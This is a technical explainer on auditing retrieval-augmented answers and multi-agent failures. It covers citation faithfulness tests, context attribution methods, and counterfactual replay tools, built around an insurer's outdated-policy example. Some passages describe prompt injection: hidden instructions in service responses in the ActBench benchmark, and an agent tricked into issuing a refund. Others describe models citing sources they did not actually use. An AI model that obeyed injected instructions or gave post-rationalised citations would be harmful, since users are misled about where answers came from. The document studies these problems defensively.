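Suppose the burst-pipe answer came with a link to the outdated policy. A customer who follows the link will find $10,000 and assume that the assistant took the figure from that page. But the small model may have reproduced $10,000 from its training data and then picked a passage that agreed. The auditor already knows that 40 of 50 unedited replays quote $10,000, so they can edit the passages and see whether that count changes.

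### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved passages. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also in the model's input and influenced the statement.

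In their example, a model has to name the capital of Germany and receives two documents, one that gives the answer and one about Berlin's nightlife. If it answers "Berlin" and cites the first, the citation is correct. But if the model already knew the answer and only looked for a matching document, the citation is post-rationalised. The text is the same either way, so nobody can tell from reading it whether this happened.

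Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations are post-rationalised by design. An auditor can see this in the span tree without running an experiment, because the search starts after the draft is finished.

Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that a source supports a claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for example, reports a faithfulness of 0.58 for a small research agent, which is the share of claims that the cited source supports. An auditor who reads such a figure in a supplier's report should check which property it measures.

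### Removing the passage

The removal test measures influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = Pr(claim, with the passage) − Pr(claim, without the passage)

For the burst-pipe run, the auditor deletes only the outdated passage from the small model's saved input. In 50 replays, the assistant quotes $10,000 four times. The influence is 40/50 − 4/50, or 0.72, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.85.

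With the passage, 80% of runs give $10,000. At most 8% of runs would have given it without the passage, so at least 72% give it only when the passage is there. If the measured rates are right, the passage was necessary for at least 72/80, or 90%, of the wrong answers.

The link to the outdated policy is therefore probably faithful as well as correct, as Wallat and colleagues use the terms. The answer is still wrong because the policy is no longer in force.

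The test doesn't show where the four remaining $10,000 answers came from. The small model may have learned the figure in training, or another passage may mention $10,000 for a different kind of damage. The test also doesn't show what would happen if the company deleted the outdated policy from its index. In the logged search, deleting it would move the current policy only from seventh place to sixth, still below the cutoff of five. Most customers would stop getting the $10,000 answer, but they still wouldn't be told $5,000.

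If the auditor can read the model's token probabilities, they can run a cheaper version that needs no new answers. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula, known as leave-one-out:

score = log Pr(saved answer, all passages) − log Pr(saved answer, all passages except one)

If removing the passage lowered the probability of the saved answer from 0.80 to 0.08, the score would be log 10, or about 2.3. This version measures the probability of the exact wording. If the model would state the same $10,000 figure in different words without the passage, the score would overstate the passage's effect on the figure.

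### Changing the figure instead

Removing the outdated passage does not rule out another explanation. The small model might have learned the $10,000 figure in training but state it only when it has a policy document to cite. Without the passage, it would then direct customers to check their documents, and the auditor would get the same results, 40 and 4.

The auditor can test this by keeping the passage but changing its figure to, say, $9,000. If about 40 of 50 replays then quote $9,000, the small model is copying the figure from the passage. If they still quote $10,000, the model is recalling the figure from memory and the citation is post-rationalised.

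Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) applied this method to six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took answers that shared a date or number with the retrieved passages, replaced that value throughout the passages and asked the question again. The share of cases in which the model repeated the original value, and so answered from memory, ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims made from memory still had a citation.

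The rate depends on how believable the replacement is. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date may be correct, so the smaller changes give the better estimate. For the same reason, $9,000 is a better test value for the insurer than $900,000.

Abbas and colleagues also found a mistake in their early runs that auditors could easily repeat. They had changed the values in the text of the passages but not in the titles, so a model could still read the original date there. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. If the outdated policy has a heading such as "Water damage: up to $10,000", the auditor has to edit the heading too.

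A model may also detect the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5 14B output both the altered value and the one it had learned in training, with a note that the source looked wrong. A program that only searches the answer for a figure will misclassify such replies, so the auditor should read a sample of them.

### How common post-rationalised citations are

The best-known estimate, "up to 57%", comes from Wallat and colleagues' 2024 experiment with Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They took short statements from its answers, usually two to four tokens long, and added each to the end of another document. Then they reran the model to see whether it cited the altered document for that statement. It did so in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated search, 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else, and 57% when the model had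 judged the document relevant but hadn't cited it.

The 57% is the share of planted statements that attracted a citation under the most favourable condition, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were post-rationalised. It excludes the 30% to 37% of cases in which the new answer didn't repeat the statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer onto a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

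The control is a run with the same passages but without the planted words:

effect of planting = Pr(cites the altered passage, with planted words) − Pr(cites it, without them)

How citations are counted matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. When the researchers counted any citation of the altered passage, the model appeared to follow the planted words 79% to 90% of the time. But it cited those passages every time without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. Planting the words therefore changed the citation rate by −10 to −21 percentage points. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the change was +11 to +20 points.

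For retrieved passages that the answer hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model, which always picked the most probable token, gives its original answer. The effect of planting there was:

| Questions | Claims whose citation moved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
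| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, which fits two of the three Wikipedia sets. The control was zero for this kind of passage, so it can't explain why 14% is so much lower than 57%. More likely reasons are the different model, the inclusion of every case in the calculation, and a prompt that allowed only one citation per sentence. Command R+ could cite several documents for the same words, so an altered document could gain a citation without displacing another.

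They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference, and in the other, an agent called R-Search was 3 points worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but not a small one. The agents were given fixed passages instead of searching for their own, so the experiment doesn't rule out an improvement in their normal use.

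A model told to answer from the passages has some reason to cite one that contains the planted words, so a moved citation doesn't necessarily mean the answer came from memory. The experiment shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, which is a good reason to distrust citations as evidence that an answer used a passage. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary answers come from memory, which the Abbas team measured more directly.

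### Why checking support is not enough

Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim can't reveal a correct but post-rationalised citation, because a correct citation is one whose passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues also tested this check on their altered passages, using four models that judge whether one text implies another. The models gave the higher support score to a claim made from memory about as often as to a claim taken from the passages.

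The support checkers missed a wrong date that they could have caught from the text they were given. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary answers, but it doesn't fit this test well, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims the model made from memory. An insurer that uses a similar checker should make sure it can tell $10,000 from $5,000.

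### When two passages carry the same figure

In a variation on the burst-pipe case, suppose that one of the five passages is an old FAQ article that repeats the $10,000 limit. The auditor could get these results:

| Passages in the small model's input | Replays that quote $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Outdated policy and FAQ article | 40 of 50 |
| Outdated policy only | 40 of 50 |
| FAQ article only | 40 of 50 |
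| Neither | 4 of 50 |

Removing either passage alone leaves the answer's probability at 0.80, so the influence is zero. Removing both has an influence of 0.72. An auditor who removed one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered and might attribute the answer to the small model's memory. One method described in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* would make that mistake automatically, because it attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge when no single removal lowers the answer's probability.

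Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, papers and slide decks. For about 20% of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere other than the place marked in the answer key. For questions about financial reports, the share was 54%.

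Yuan and colleagues then covered facts with grey boxes and asked four models the questions again. When only the marked copy was covered, GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 94% of the answers it had previously got right. When every copy they had found was covered, it gave 53%. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct with one copy covered but not with all of them covered. They chose these questions because the facts had copies, and each model's result rests on only 25 to 32 answers, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general.

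The remedy is to find all the copies and remove them together. The team had a model look for passages that state the same fact, which closed 78% of the gap between covering one copy and covering all known copies. A plain text search removed the answers at least as well, but it covered three times as much of the page. In the insurer example, a search for "$10,000" would also find the limit for stolen jewellery.

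Even removing every copy can't show which one the small model read. The auditor could test this by putting $9,000 in the policy and $11,000 in the FAQ article and seeing which figure appears in the answer. But the original input had no such conflict, so the model may use a different source than it did originally.

### When the model already knew, or turns to another passage

Removing a passage also gives a misleading result when the model has memorized the fact. The model can take a figure from the passage, yet produce the same figure from memory when the passage is removed. The measured influence is then close to zero even though the model used the passage.

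Abbas and colleagues' results suggest that models often use a passage even when they could answer without it. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of its claims, but when the researchers altered the value in the passages, it followed the altered value in 191 of those cases. Removing the passages would probably have left many of these 191 answers unchanged, and an auditor would have wrongly called their citations post-rationalised. Altering the value avoids this error because the passage and the model's memory then give different answers.

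The model may also use a passage it would otherwise have ignored. With the outdated policy removed, it might take the $10,000 figure from an example in the advice on frozen pipes. Removal would then understate the policy's influence. The passages after the policy also move up, which could change the answer if the model relies more on earlier passages. The auditor can check for this by replacing the policy with an unrelated passage of similar length. If the assistant quotes $10,000 about as often with the replacement as without it, the change of position probably isn't important.

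### Comparing the methods

Testing one passage takes two sets of replays, but an auditor may want to score every passage or sentence in a long input. **ContextCite**, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe, does this by fitting a simple formula:

1. Randomly keep or drop each sentence of the input, and repeat this at least 32 times.
2. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would write the saved answer.
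3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present, using a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
5. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

The penalty works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough to score 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98 removals. The method matched or beat leave-one-out, attention scores, gradients and text similarity at predicting how removing sentences affects the answer. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

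**Shapley values** come from the theory of dividing a payoff among players. A passage's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the passages could be added. In the two-copy case, the outdated policy adds 0.72 if it is added before the FAQ article and nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.36. The FAQ article also scores 0.36.

A linear model fitted to the four probabilities gives the same weights. It predicts that the answer will be $10,000 in 98% of runs with both passages, 62% with one and 26% with neither, but the true rates are 80%, 80% and 8%. The poor fit is a sign that the passages overlap. Using log-odds, as ContextCite does, changes the numbers but not the pattern. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the marked copy of a repeated fact received only about a third of the ContextCite score of an unrepeated fact.

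Splitting the credit is better than giving both copies zero, but an engineer could still misread a score of 0.36 to mean that deleting the outdated policy would prevent nearly half of the wrong answers. Deleting it would prevent none of them, because the FAQ article would still be in place.

The computation needed for Shapley values grows quickly with the number of passages. Five passages have 32 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) limits the computation by sampling about ten combinations per passage, or about 200 for 20 passages. It also warns that its calculation treats documents as independent, which is unrealistic when they all answer the same query. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model to score the sources and measures its accuracy by how closely its ranking matches the full Shapley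 ranking, which can't reveal errors that both rankings share.

**Attention scores** measure how much weight the model gives each part of the input as it writes. A single run produces them with almost no extra computation, but they are unreliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that they worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that when passages overlapped, removing the parts with the highest attention scores reduced the answer's probability less than removing those with the lowest.

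Other methods **inspect the model's internals** in more detail. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents MIRAGE, which finds the words in an answer that depend on the context and links them to the documents that contributed to them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) swapped internal signals between runs of Llama 3.1 8B to find the components that determine whether the model adds a citation. Those components relied heavily on shortcuts such as matching names, which may help explain why four planted words can move a citation. However, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that a component's measured effect can change with what researchers put in its place.

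| Method | Cost for 5 passages | Cost for 20 passages | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 versions of the input | 21 versions | Replays or token probabilities | Gives zero to both copies of a repeated fact |
| Fitted linear model | Up to 32 versions | 32 to 256 versions | Token probabilities | Splits credit between copies |
| Shapley values | 32 versions | About 200 sampled, over a million in full | Replays or token probabilities | Splits credit between copies, and costs the most |
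| Attention scores | 1 run | 1 run | The model's weights | Reliability varies between models |
| MIRAGE | 3 passes through the model | 3 passes | The model's weights | Doesn't test what happens without the passage |
| Changing the figure | 2 versions | 2 versions | Replays | Needs a specific value to change |

If the auditor uses replays, each version may need 50 of them. Scoring five passages with Shapley values would then take 1,600 replays, compared with 300 for leave-one-out.

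None of the scoring methods is good at identifying answers that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured the chance that a method ranks a from-memory claim as more suspicious than a claim taken from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen2.5 7B, ContextCite scored 0.51 and leave-one-out scored 0.54. The team's own method, which compares the model's uncertainty at the disputed word with and without the passages, averaged 0.79 across the six models. But when they used it to flag claims, more than half of the flags were wrong, because from-memory claims were rare. The method also mainly detects whether the model knew the value, not whether it used that knowledge. For a single disputed figure, changing the figure in the passages is more informative, but it takes more compute because the model has to write new answers.

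### Summaries and research agents

All these tests start from the text the model received, which may not be the original source. Some systems shorten passages with a summarising model before the answering model reads them. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tested one such set-up and found that the summaries supported 86% of its citations, but the source text supported only 12%. The exact gap is uncertain because the same language model matched the summaries to their sources and scored the citations, and no human checked the results.

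If the insurer's system summarised its passages, the small model could use a summary that omitted the words "no longer in force". The removal test would correctly show that the answer depended on the summary, but the auditor would have to compare the summary with the policy to find the omission.

Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, can have several such steps. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compared each sentence of a report with the plan, research notes and list of sources available to the writing model. This comparison can show whether a mistake was already in the research notes or first appeared in the final report.

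Published scores for these agents mostly measure whether the cited pages support the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy, the share of claims that the cited page supports, ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. An agent could score 94% even if it had written many of the claims from memory.

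A few projects do measure how sources influence an answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores an answer's correctness, the match between its citations and the expected sources, and the effect of removing each source. Yu and colleagues filtered the training data for their tool-using agent by removing each cited tool result and discarding the record if the answer and its citations stayed the same. They recognised that an unchanged answer could mean that the result was redundant, that the agent could recover the information elsewhere, or that the cited source had never supported the claim.

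If an auditor removes a web page and reruns an agent that can search again, the agent may find the same fact on another site and write the same sentence. To test whether the report used the removed page, the auditor should keep the later searches fixed and rerun only the writing step. Rerunning the whole agent instead tests whether it would have reached the same conclusion without the page.

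## Finding which step caused the outcome

Editing the passages can show that the small model took the $10,000 from the outdated policy. It doesn't show whether the router, which chose the small model, mattered more than the cutoff, which dropped the current policy. An engineer or a language model can act as a transcript judge, reading the log and naming the decisive step. This is the quickest way to get an opinion, but the judge reruns nothing, so its verdict is a guess about what would have happened if that step had gone differently.

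### How often transcript judges are right

The 2025 benchmark Who&When tests judges on logs of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Annotators labelled one decisive error in each log, the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. A judge must name that exact step to be counted as correct at the step level. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the best step-level accuracy as about 14%.

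Newer judges do better, mostly because they are given help reading the log. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which turns a log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps and works backwards through it. *FALAT* (2026) also follows the dependencies between steps. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter, DuoTrace, on successful runs. It picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes them to a judge, along with the steps directly above and below them in the tree.

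| Judge | Exact step, 58 longer logs from hand-built systems | Exact step, 126 shorter logs from automatically built systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 19.0% | 38.9% |
| *FALAT* | 29.1% | 46.0% |
| CHIEF | 29.3% | 52.0% |
| CORRECT, an existing judging method, with DuoTrace | 31.0% | 58.7% |

Log length is a large part of the difficulty. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that accuracy in the original Who&When tests averaged around 15% on logs of ten steps and fell almost to zero on logs of nearly 100 steps.

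Finding a step close to the right one can still narrow the search. *FALAT* named a step within five of the right one in up to 53% of the longer logs, so an engineer would often need to read only 11 steps. This would help little with the burst-pipe trace, which has only seven spans, because a window of five steps on either side would cover at least six of them.

The judge also needs to see what each step received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes the inputs to every step. The best judge that only read the traces named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, step-level accuracy fell to about 17%. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the failures from two of the benchmark's three systems have 25.1 candidate steps on average,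 so both step-level results are well above random guessing. But an insurer that saves only what its models wrote should expect its judge's step-level accuracy to be closer to the lower figure.

Chen and colleagues also let the judge rerun the system from the steps it had flagged as possible causes. Accuracy rose only to 33.3%, which means the judge correctly attributed about seven more of the 220 failures. One likely reason is that these reruns changed a step's input and then covered only three further steps, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out. Another is that the correct answers came from experts, so the benchmark would count it as a mistake if a rerun revealed a cause the experts had missed.

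*Who&When Pro* (2026) instead gets its labels by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, injecting one error and letting the run fail. This produced 12,326 failures from 26 benchmarks, each with a known error in a known place. The method removes most of the doubt about the labels, but every failure has a single planted cause. A judge could do well on such cases and still struggle with the burst-pipe run, where the current policy was missing only because it ranked seventh and the cutoff was five.

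### When several answers are right

Some of the low scores reflect doubtful labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In some, the agents had tried several plans, each failing for a different reason. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. *DoVer* found no clear error at the labelled step in seven of the 14. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

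*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable explanations. Three hired experts marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

An expert reading the burst-pipe log might mark the cutoff because it dropped the current policy. Another might mark the draft because the small model quoted a limit without checking the policy's date. Neither would be wrong, since changing either step could have prevented the error.

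In and colleagues therefore changed the scoring. They ran each judge three times, ranked the steps by how often it had marked them, and compared this with the experts' ranking. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for placing the steps with the most expert votes near the top. On logs from hand-built systems, the best single model scored 0.44 and random rankings scored 0.13. On logs from automatically built systems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Combining one run each from three different models raised the score on logs from hand-built systems to 0.50.

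They conclude that judges did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks assumed a single cause, not because the models lacked ability. Their evidence partly supports this. Judges clearly do much better than chance when several answers count, and doubtful labels have made them look worse than they are. But 0.44 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the experts didn't rerun anything either. A high score means that a judge picks out the same steps as experienced people do, so its choices are a good guide to what an auditor should test first.

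Even experts who agree about the facts can name different steps because they define the cause differently. Who&When defines it as the earliest correctable error. TraceElephant assigns it to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the error and missed it. If the insurer had told the editing model to check every figure, the cause would be the edit under TraceElephant's definition, but could still be the cutoff under Who&When's. An auditor who uses a human or automated judge should state the definition in advance.

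### A pattern that came from the benchmark

Counting causes across thousands of logs doesn't solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, to find where the instructions that led to unsafe actions had been hidden. In 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks they could classify, the instructions were in responses from online services, which seems to show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

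The benchmark's designers had put the malicious instructions in service responses in 225 of the 266 task pairs with a clear label. That share, 84.6%, is almost the same as the share among successful attacks. After adjusting for the type of attack and unsafe behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated an odds ratio of 1.15 for service responses compared with local files, where 1 means no difference. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are consistent with a higher risk from service responses, a lower one or no difference.

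In 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the others, the researchers could tell from the records when the agent first encountered the malicious instructions. Looking only at runs where the agent had definitely read them could therefore introduce a new bias.

An insurer could easily make the same mistake by blaming the small model because it wrote 85 of last month's 100 wrong answers. If that model also handled 8,500 of the 10,000 questions, both models gave a wrong answer 1% of the time. Even a higher error rate for the small model wouldn't show that the model was at fault, because the router doesn't assign questions at random.

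### Changing a step and running forward

Shah replaces the judge's guess with an experiment. Causal Agent Replay (CAR), the open-source tool that the paper presents, treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each event depends on earlier events and on chance:

run = starting state, (action 1, result 1), (action 2, result 2), …, outcome

Before each action, the agent's state consists of its instructions, the available tools and all the messages so far. The agent chooses an action partly at random, and a tool may return a result. The user supplies a function that scores the outcome from 0 to 1. In the burst-pipe case, the score could be 1 if the final answer gives $10,000 and 0 if it doesn't.

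An intervention changes one of these events, keeps everything before it and lets the agent make all its later choices again. Since those choices can vary, CAR repeats the process and reports how often each outcome occurs, with confidence intervals. It offers five operations:

| Operation | What changes | A possible use in the burst-pipe run |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | The same model makes the choice again | The small model writes a new draft from the same input |
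| `do_action` | The auditor sets the action | The draft gives $5,000 |
| `do_observation` | The auditor replaces a tool's result | The search results include the current policy |
| `do_context` | The auditor edits the earlier messages | The customer mentions when their policy began |
| `do_policy` | Another model takes over from that step | The large model writes the draft |

The last operation replaces the model for all later steps as well. To test only the drafting model, the insurer would have to switch back to Claude Opus 4.8 for the edit.

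CAR uses the first operation to search for the decisive step. It redraws each step in turn and measures:

effect of a step = 1 − Pr(bad outcome when the agent redraws that step)

The 1 represents the original run, which is known to have ended badly. The difficulty is that redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. With invented numbers, 50 redraws of each step might give:

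| Redrawn step | Steps that change with it | Runs with a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | All the later ones | 20 of 50 | 0.60 |
| Decide to refund | Issuing and confirming | 20 of 50 | 0.60 |
| Issue the refund | Confirming | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | None | 50 of 50 | 0 |

The lookup was harmless, but it has the same measured effect as the decision because the agent makes the decision again each time. CAR therefore chooses the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, after which the refund was certain. Shah calls this step the point of commitment.

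In the burst-pipe run, redrawing the draft gives the baseline result of 40 wrong answers in 50, an effect of 0.20. If redrawing only the edit left the $10,000 in place every time, CAR would choose the draft. That would be a sensible choice for the last step where chance could have prevented the wrong answer, but a poor guide to what needs fixing, because the small model was working from passages that didn't include the current limit.

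Redrawing also can't detect an error that the system makes every time. The router will send a score of 0.41 to the small model in every rerun because 0.41 is below 0.50, and the cutoff will always drop the passage in seventh place, so both steps get an effect of zero. If the small model had written $10,000 in all 50 redraws, CAR would have found no decisive step. For steps like these, the auditor has to set a different value and measure the change from the replay baseline.

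The number of runs can also affect which step the rule chooses. Suppose the refund agent cancels the refund 2% of the time just before issuing it. With 50 runs, the auditor would probably miss this. With several thousand, the interval would exclude zero, and the rule would switch from a step with an effect of 0.60 to one with an effect of 0.02. It is safer to report the effect of every step along with the rule's choice.

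Shah validated CAR only on two synthetic cases, where the correct answer was built in. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and CAR found it. In the other, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. These tests show that the calculations can recover a known cause, but not how well CAR works on real agents. The demonstrations used simulated tools, and CAR does not cover tools with real side effects. Shah also prefers rules to language models for scoring outcomes, because a model's scores add noise.

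### Testing a suspicion by repairing the run

Another approach is to correct the suspected step and see whether the run now succeeds. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, first divides a failed run into trials, each beginning with a new plan. In each trial, a language model identifies a suspected step and writes a correction, which can be a better plan or a clearer instruction to another agent. DoVer then restores the run to that step, applies the correction and continues from there. It does this three times for each trial.

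The corrections led to success in 17.6% of reruns on the tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on a set of easier tasks and 49.0% on mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues also used the reruns to classify each original suspicion. They counted it as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the correction at least twice but made little progress.

| Verdict on the suspicion | Who&When tasks (171 trials) | Easier tasks (63 trials) |
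|---|---|---|
| Validated | 27 (16%) | 22 (35%) |
| Partially validated | 8 (5%) | 8 (13%) |
| Refuted | 31 (18%) | 15 (24%) |
| Inconclusive | 105 (61%) | 18 (29%) |

In one refuted case, the judge reported that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file about train passengers, but the agent had already opened the file. When DoVer instructed the agent to open it, the agent did so and the task still failed. In an inconclusive case, DoVer instructed the same type of agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. After Ma and colleagues added the missing tool, DoVer's corrections could solve the task.

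A successful repair is weaker evidence about the cause than it may appear. A good instruction can help an agent get around a problem that began elsewhere, and Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each fix the same run. A rerun can also succeed by chance. If an unedited rerun succeeds 20% of the time, as in the burst-pipe baseline, a useless correction has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least twice in three attempts. Two other repair methods they tested, which start from the finished answer, fixed none of 26 failures, but that comparison doesn't show how often an unedited rerun from the suspected step would have succeeded.

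*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks a suspected step, reruns the agent with a correction based on that diagnosis, and uses any change from failure to success as evidence when deciding which step caused the failure. It located errors more accurately than other methods using the same judging model on all four benchmarks tested, with the largest gains on structured tool use. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the experiments also included placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step. These controls are useful because an agent might do better after any message that prompts it to recheck its work.

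The opposite experiment is to damage a run. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes replacing a search query or a piece of evidence at one stage of an agent's research, then letting the agent continue from the next stage. If the replacement is a specific wrong fact, researchers can tell whether the agent copied it or made an unrelated error. The agent has to keep running after the change, because researchers can't tell from an edited log whether it would have noticed the problem and recovered.

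Papers often use the word "counterfactual" for methods that don't rerun any of the system's steps. In *DCFA*, a language model predicts how a corrected step would have changed the outcome. CHIEF's counterfactual stage also works from the log. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and reruns the later ones, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that it predicts their results when it can't rerun them. An auditor who buys such a tool should check which steps it actually reran.

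### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for claims that something in an agent's history (the messages and results it had seen) caused it to fail. The researcher should restore the run to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. They should repeat this many times unless they can replay the run exactly, and publish a measured replay agreement rate. A method that estimates causes without rerunning each case is acceptable if researchers have validated it on representative cases where reruns established the cause.

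They describe four ways to change the history:

| Change | What it tests | A possible burst-pipe version |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Whether the error mattered | Correct the draft to $5,000 before the edit |
| Keep the words but change who said them | Whether the source mattered | Present the $10,000 to the editing model as the customer's own claim |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Whether the content or just the amount of text mattered | Replace the frozen-pipe advice with an unrelated passage |
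| Insert an error | Whether such an error is enough to cause the failure | Add the outdated limit to a run that went well |

In one experiment, researchers presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or its memory. The difference in how often models openly corrected it ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. A judge who read only the claim would miss the effect of where it appeared to come from.

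Correcting a message can also create a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose the assistant had opened a claim with a $10,000 limit before it replied. If the auditor corrects the message but not the claim, the next model receives two different limits. To measure the full effect of the error, the auditor has to rerun the system from a point before the error or correct both the message and the claim.

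The standard is only a proposal, and neither of the experiments in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's paper applies it. They found that no existing method, including DoVer, REFLECT and CAR, fully meets it, because none reports a measured replay agreement rate. Still, its main requirement seems reasonable for an insurer. If the insurer tells a regulator that the cutoff caused the burst-pipe error, it should be able to say how often the error occurs with a different cutoff.

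### Dividing the effect between the router and the cutoff

Testing one step at a time can give a misleading total when a failure happens only if two steps both go wrong, as in Shah's second synthetic case. Correcting either step alone prevents the failure, so the two measured effects add up to twice the total effect. If the auditor tests each step with the other already corrected, neither appears to matter.

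Shapley values avoid this problem when dividing credit between steps, as they do for passages. In Shah's test, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about zero. The sum was 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

The auditor can replay the burst-pipe run with all four combinations of two changes: sending the question to the large model, and raising the cutoff to seven so that the model also receives the current policy. Everything else stays the same.

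| Model | Current policy | Wrong answers in 50 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Dropped, as it happened | 40 | 0.80 |
| Large | Dropped | 30 | 0.60 |
| Small | Included | 15 | 0.30 |
| Large | Included | 2 | 0.04 |

Changing the router's choice lowers the rate by 0.20 if the policy is still missing and by 0.26 if it is there. Raising the cutoff lowers the rate by 0.50 with the small model and 0.56 with the large one. There are only two possible orders, so each share is a simple average:

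router's share = (0.20 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.23

cutoff's share = (0.50 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.53

The shares sum to 0.76, the whole drop in the rate of wrong answers from 0.80 before the changes to 0.04 after both.

With 50 runs per combination, the 95% intervals are about 0.12 to 0.34 for the router's share and 0.42 to 0.64 for the cutoff's. The cutoff's share is 0.30 larger, with an interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.49, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the cutoff mattered more. The auditor can't tell from these runs whether the two changes reinforce each other. The router's effect is 0.06 larger when the current policy is included, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

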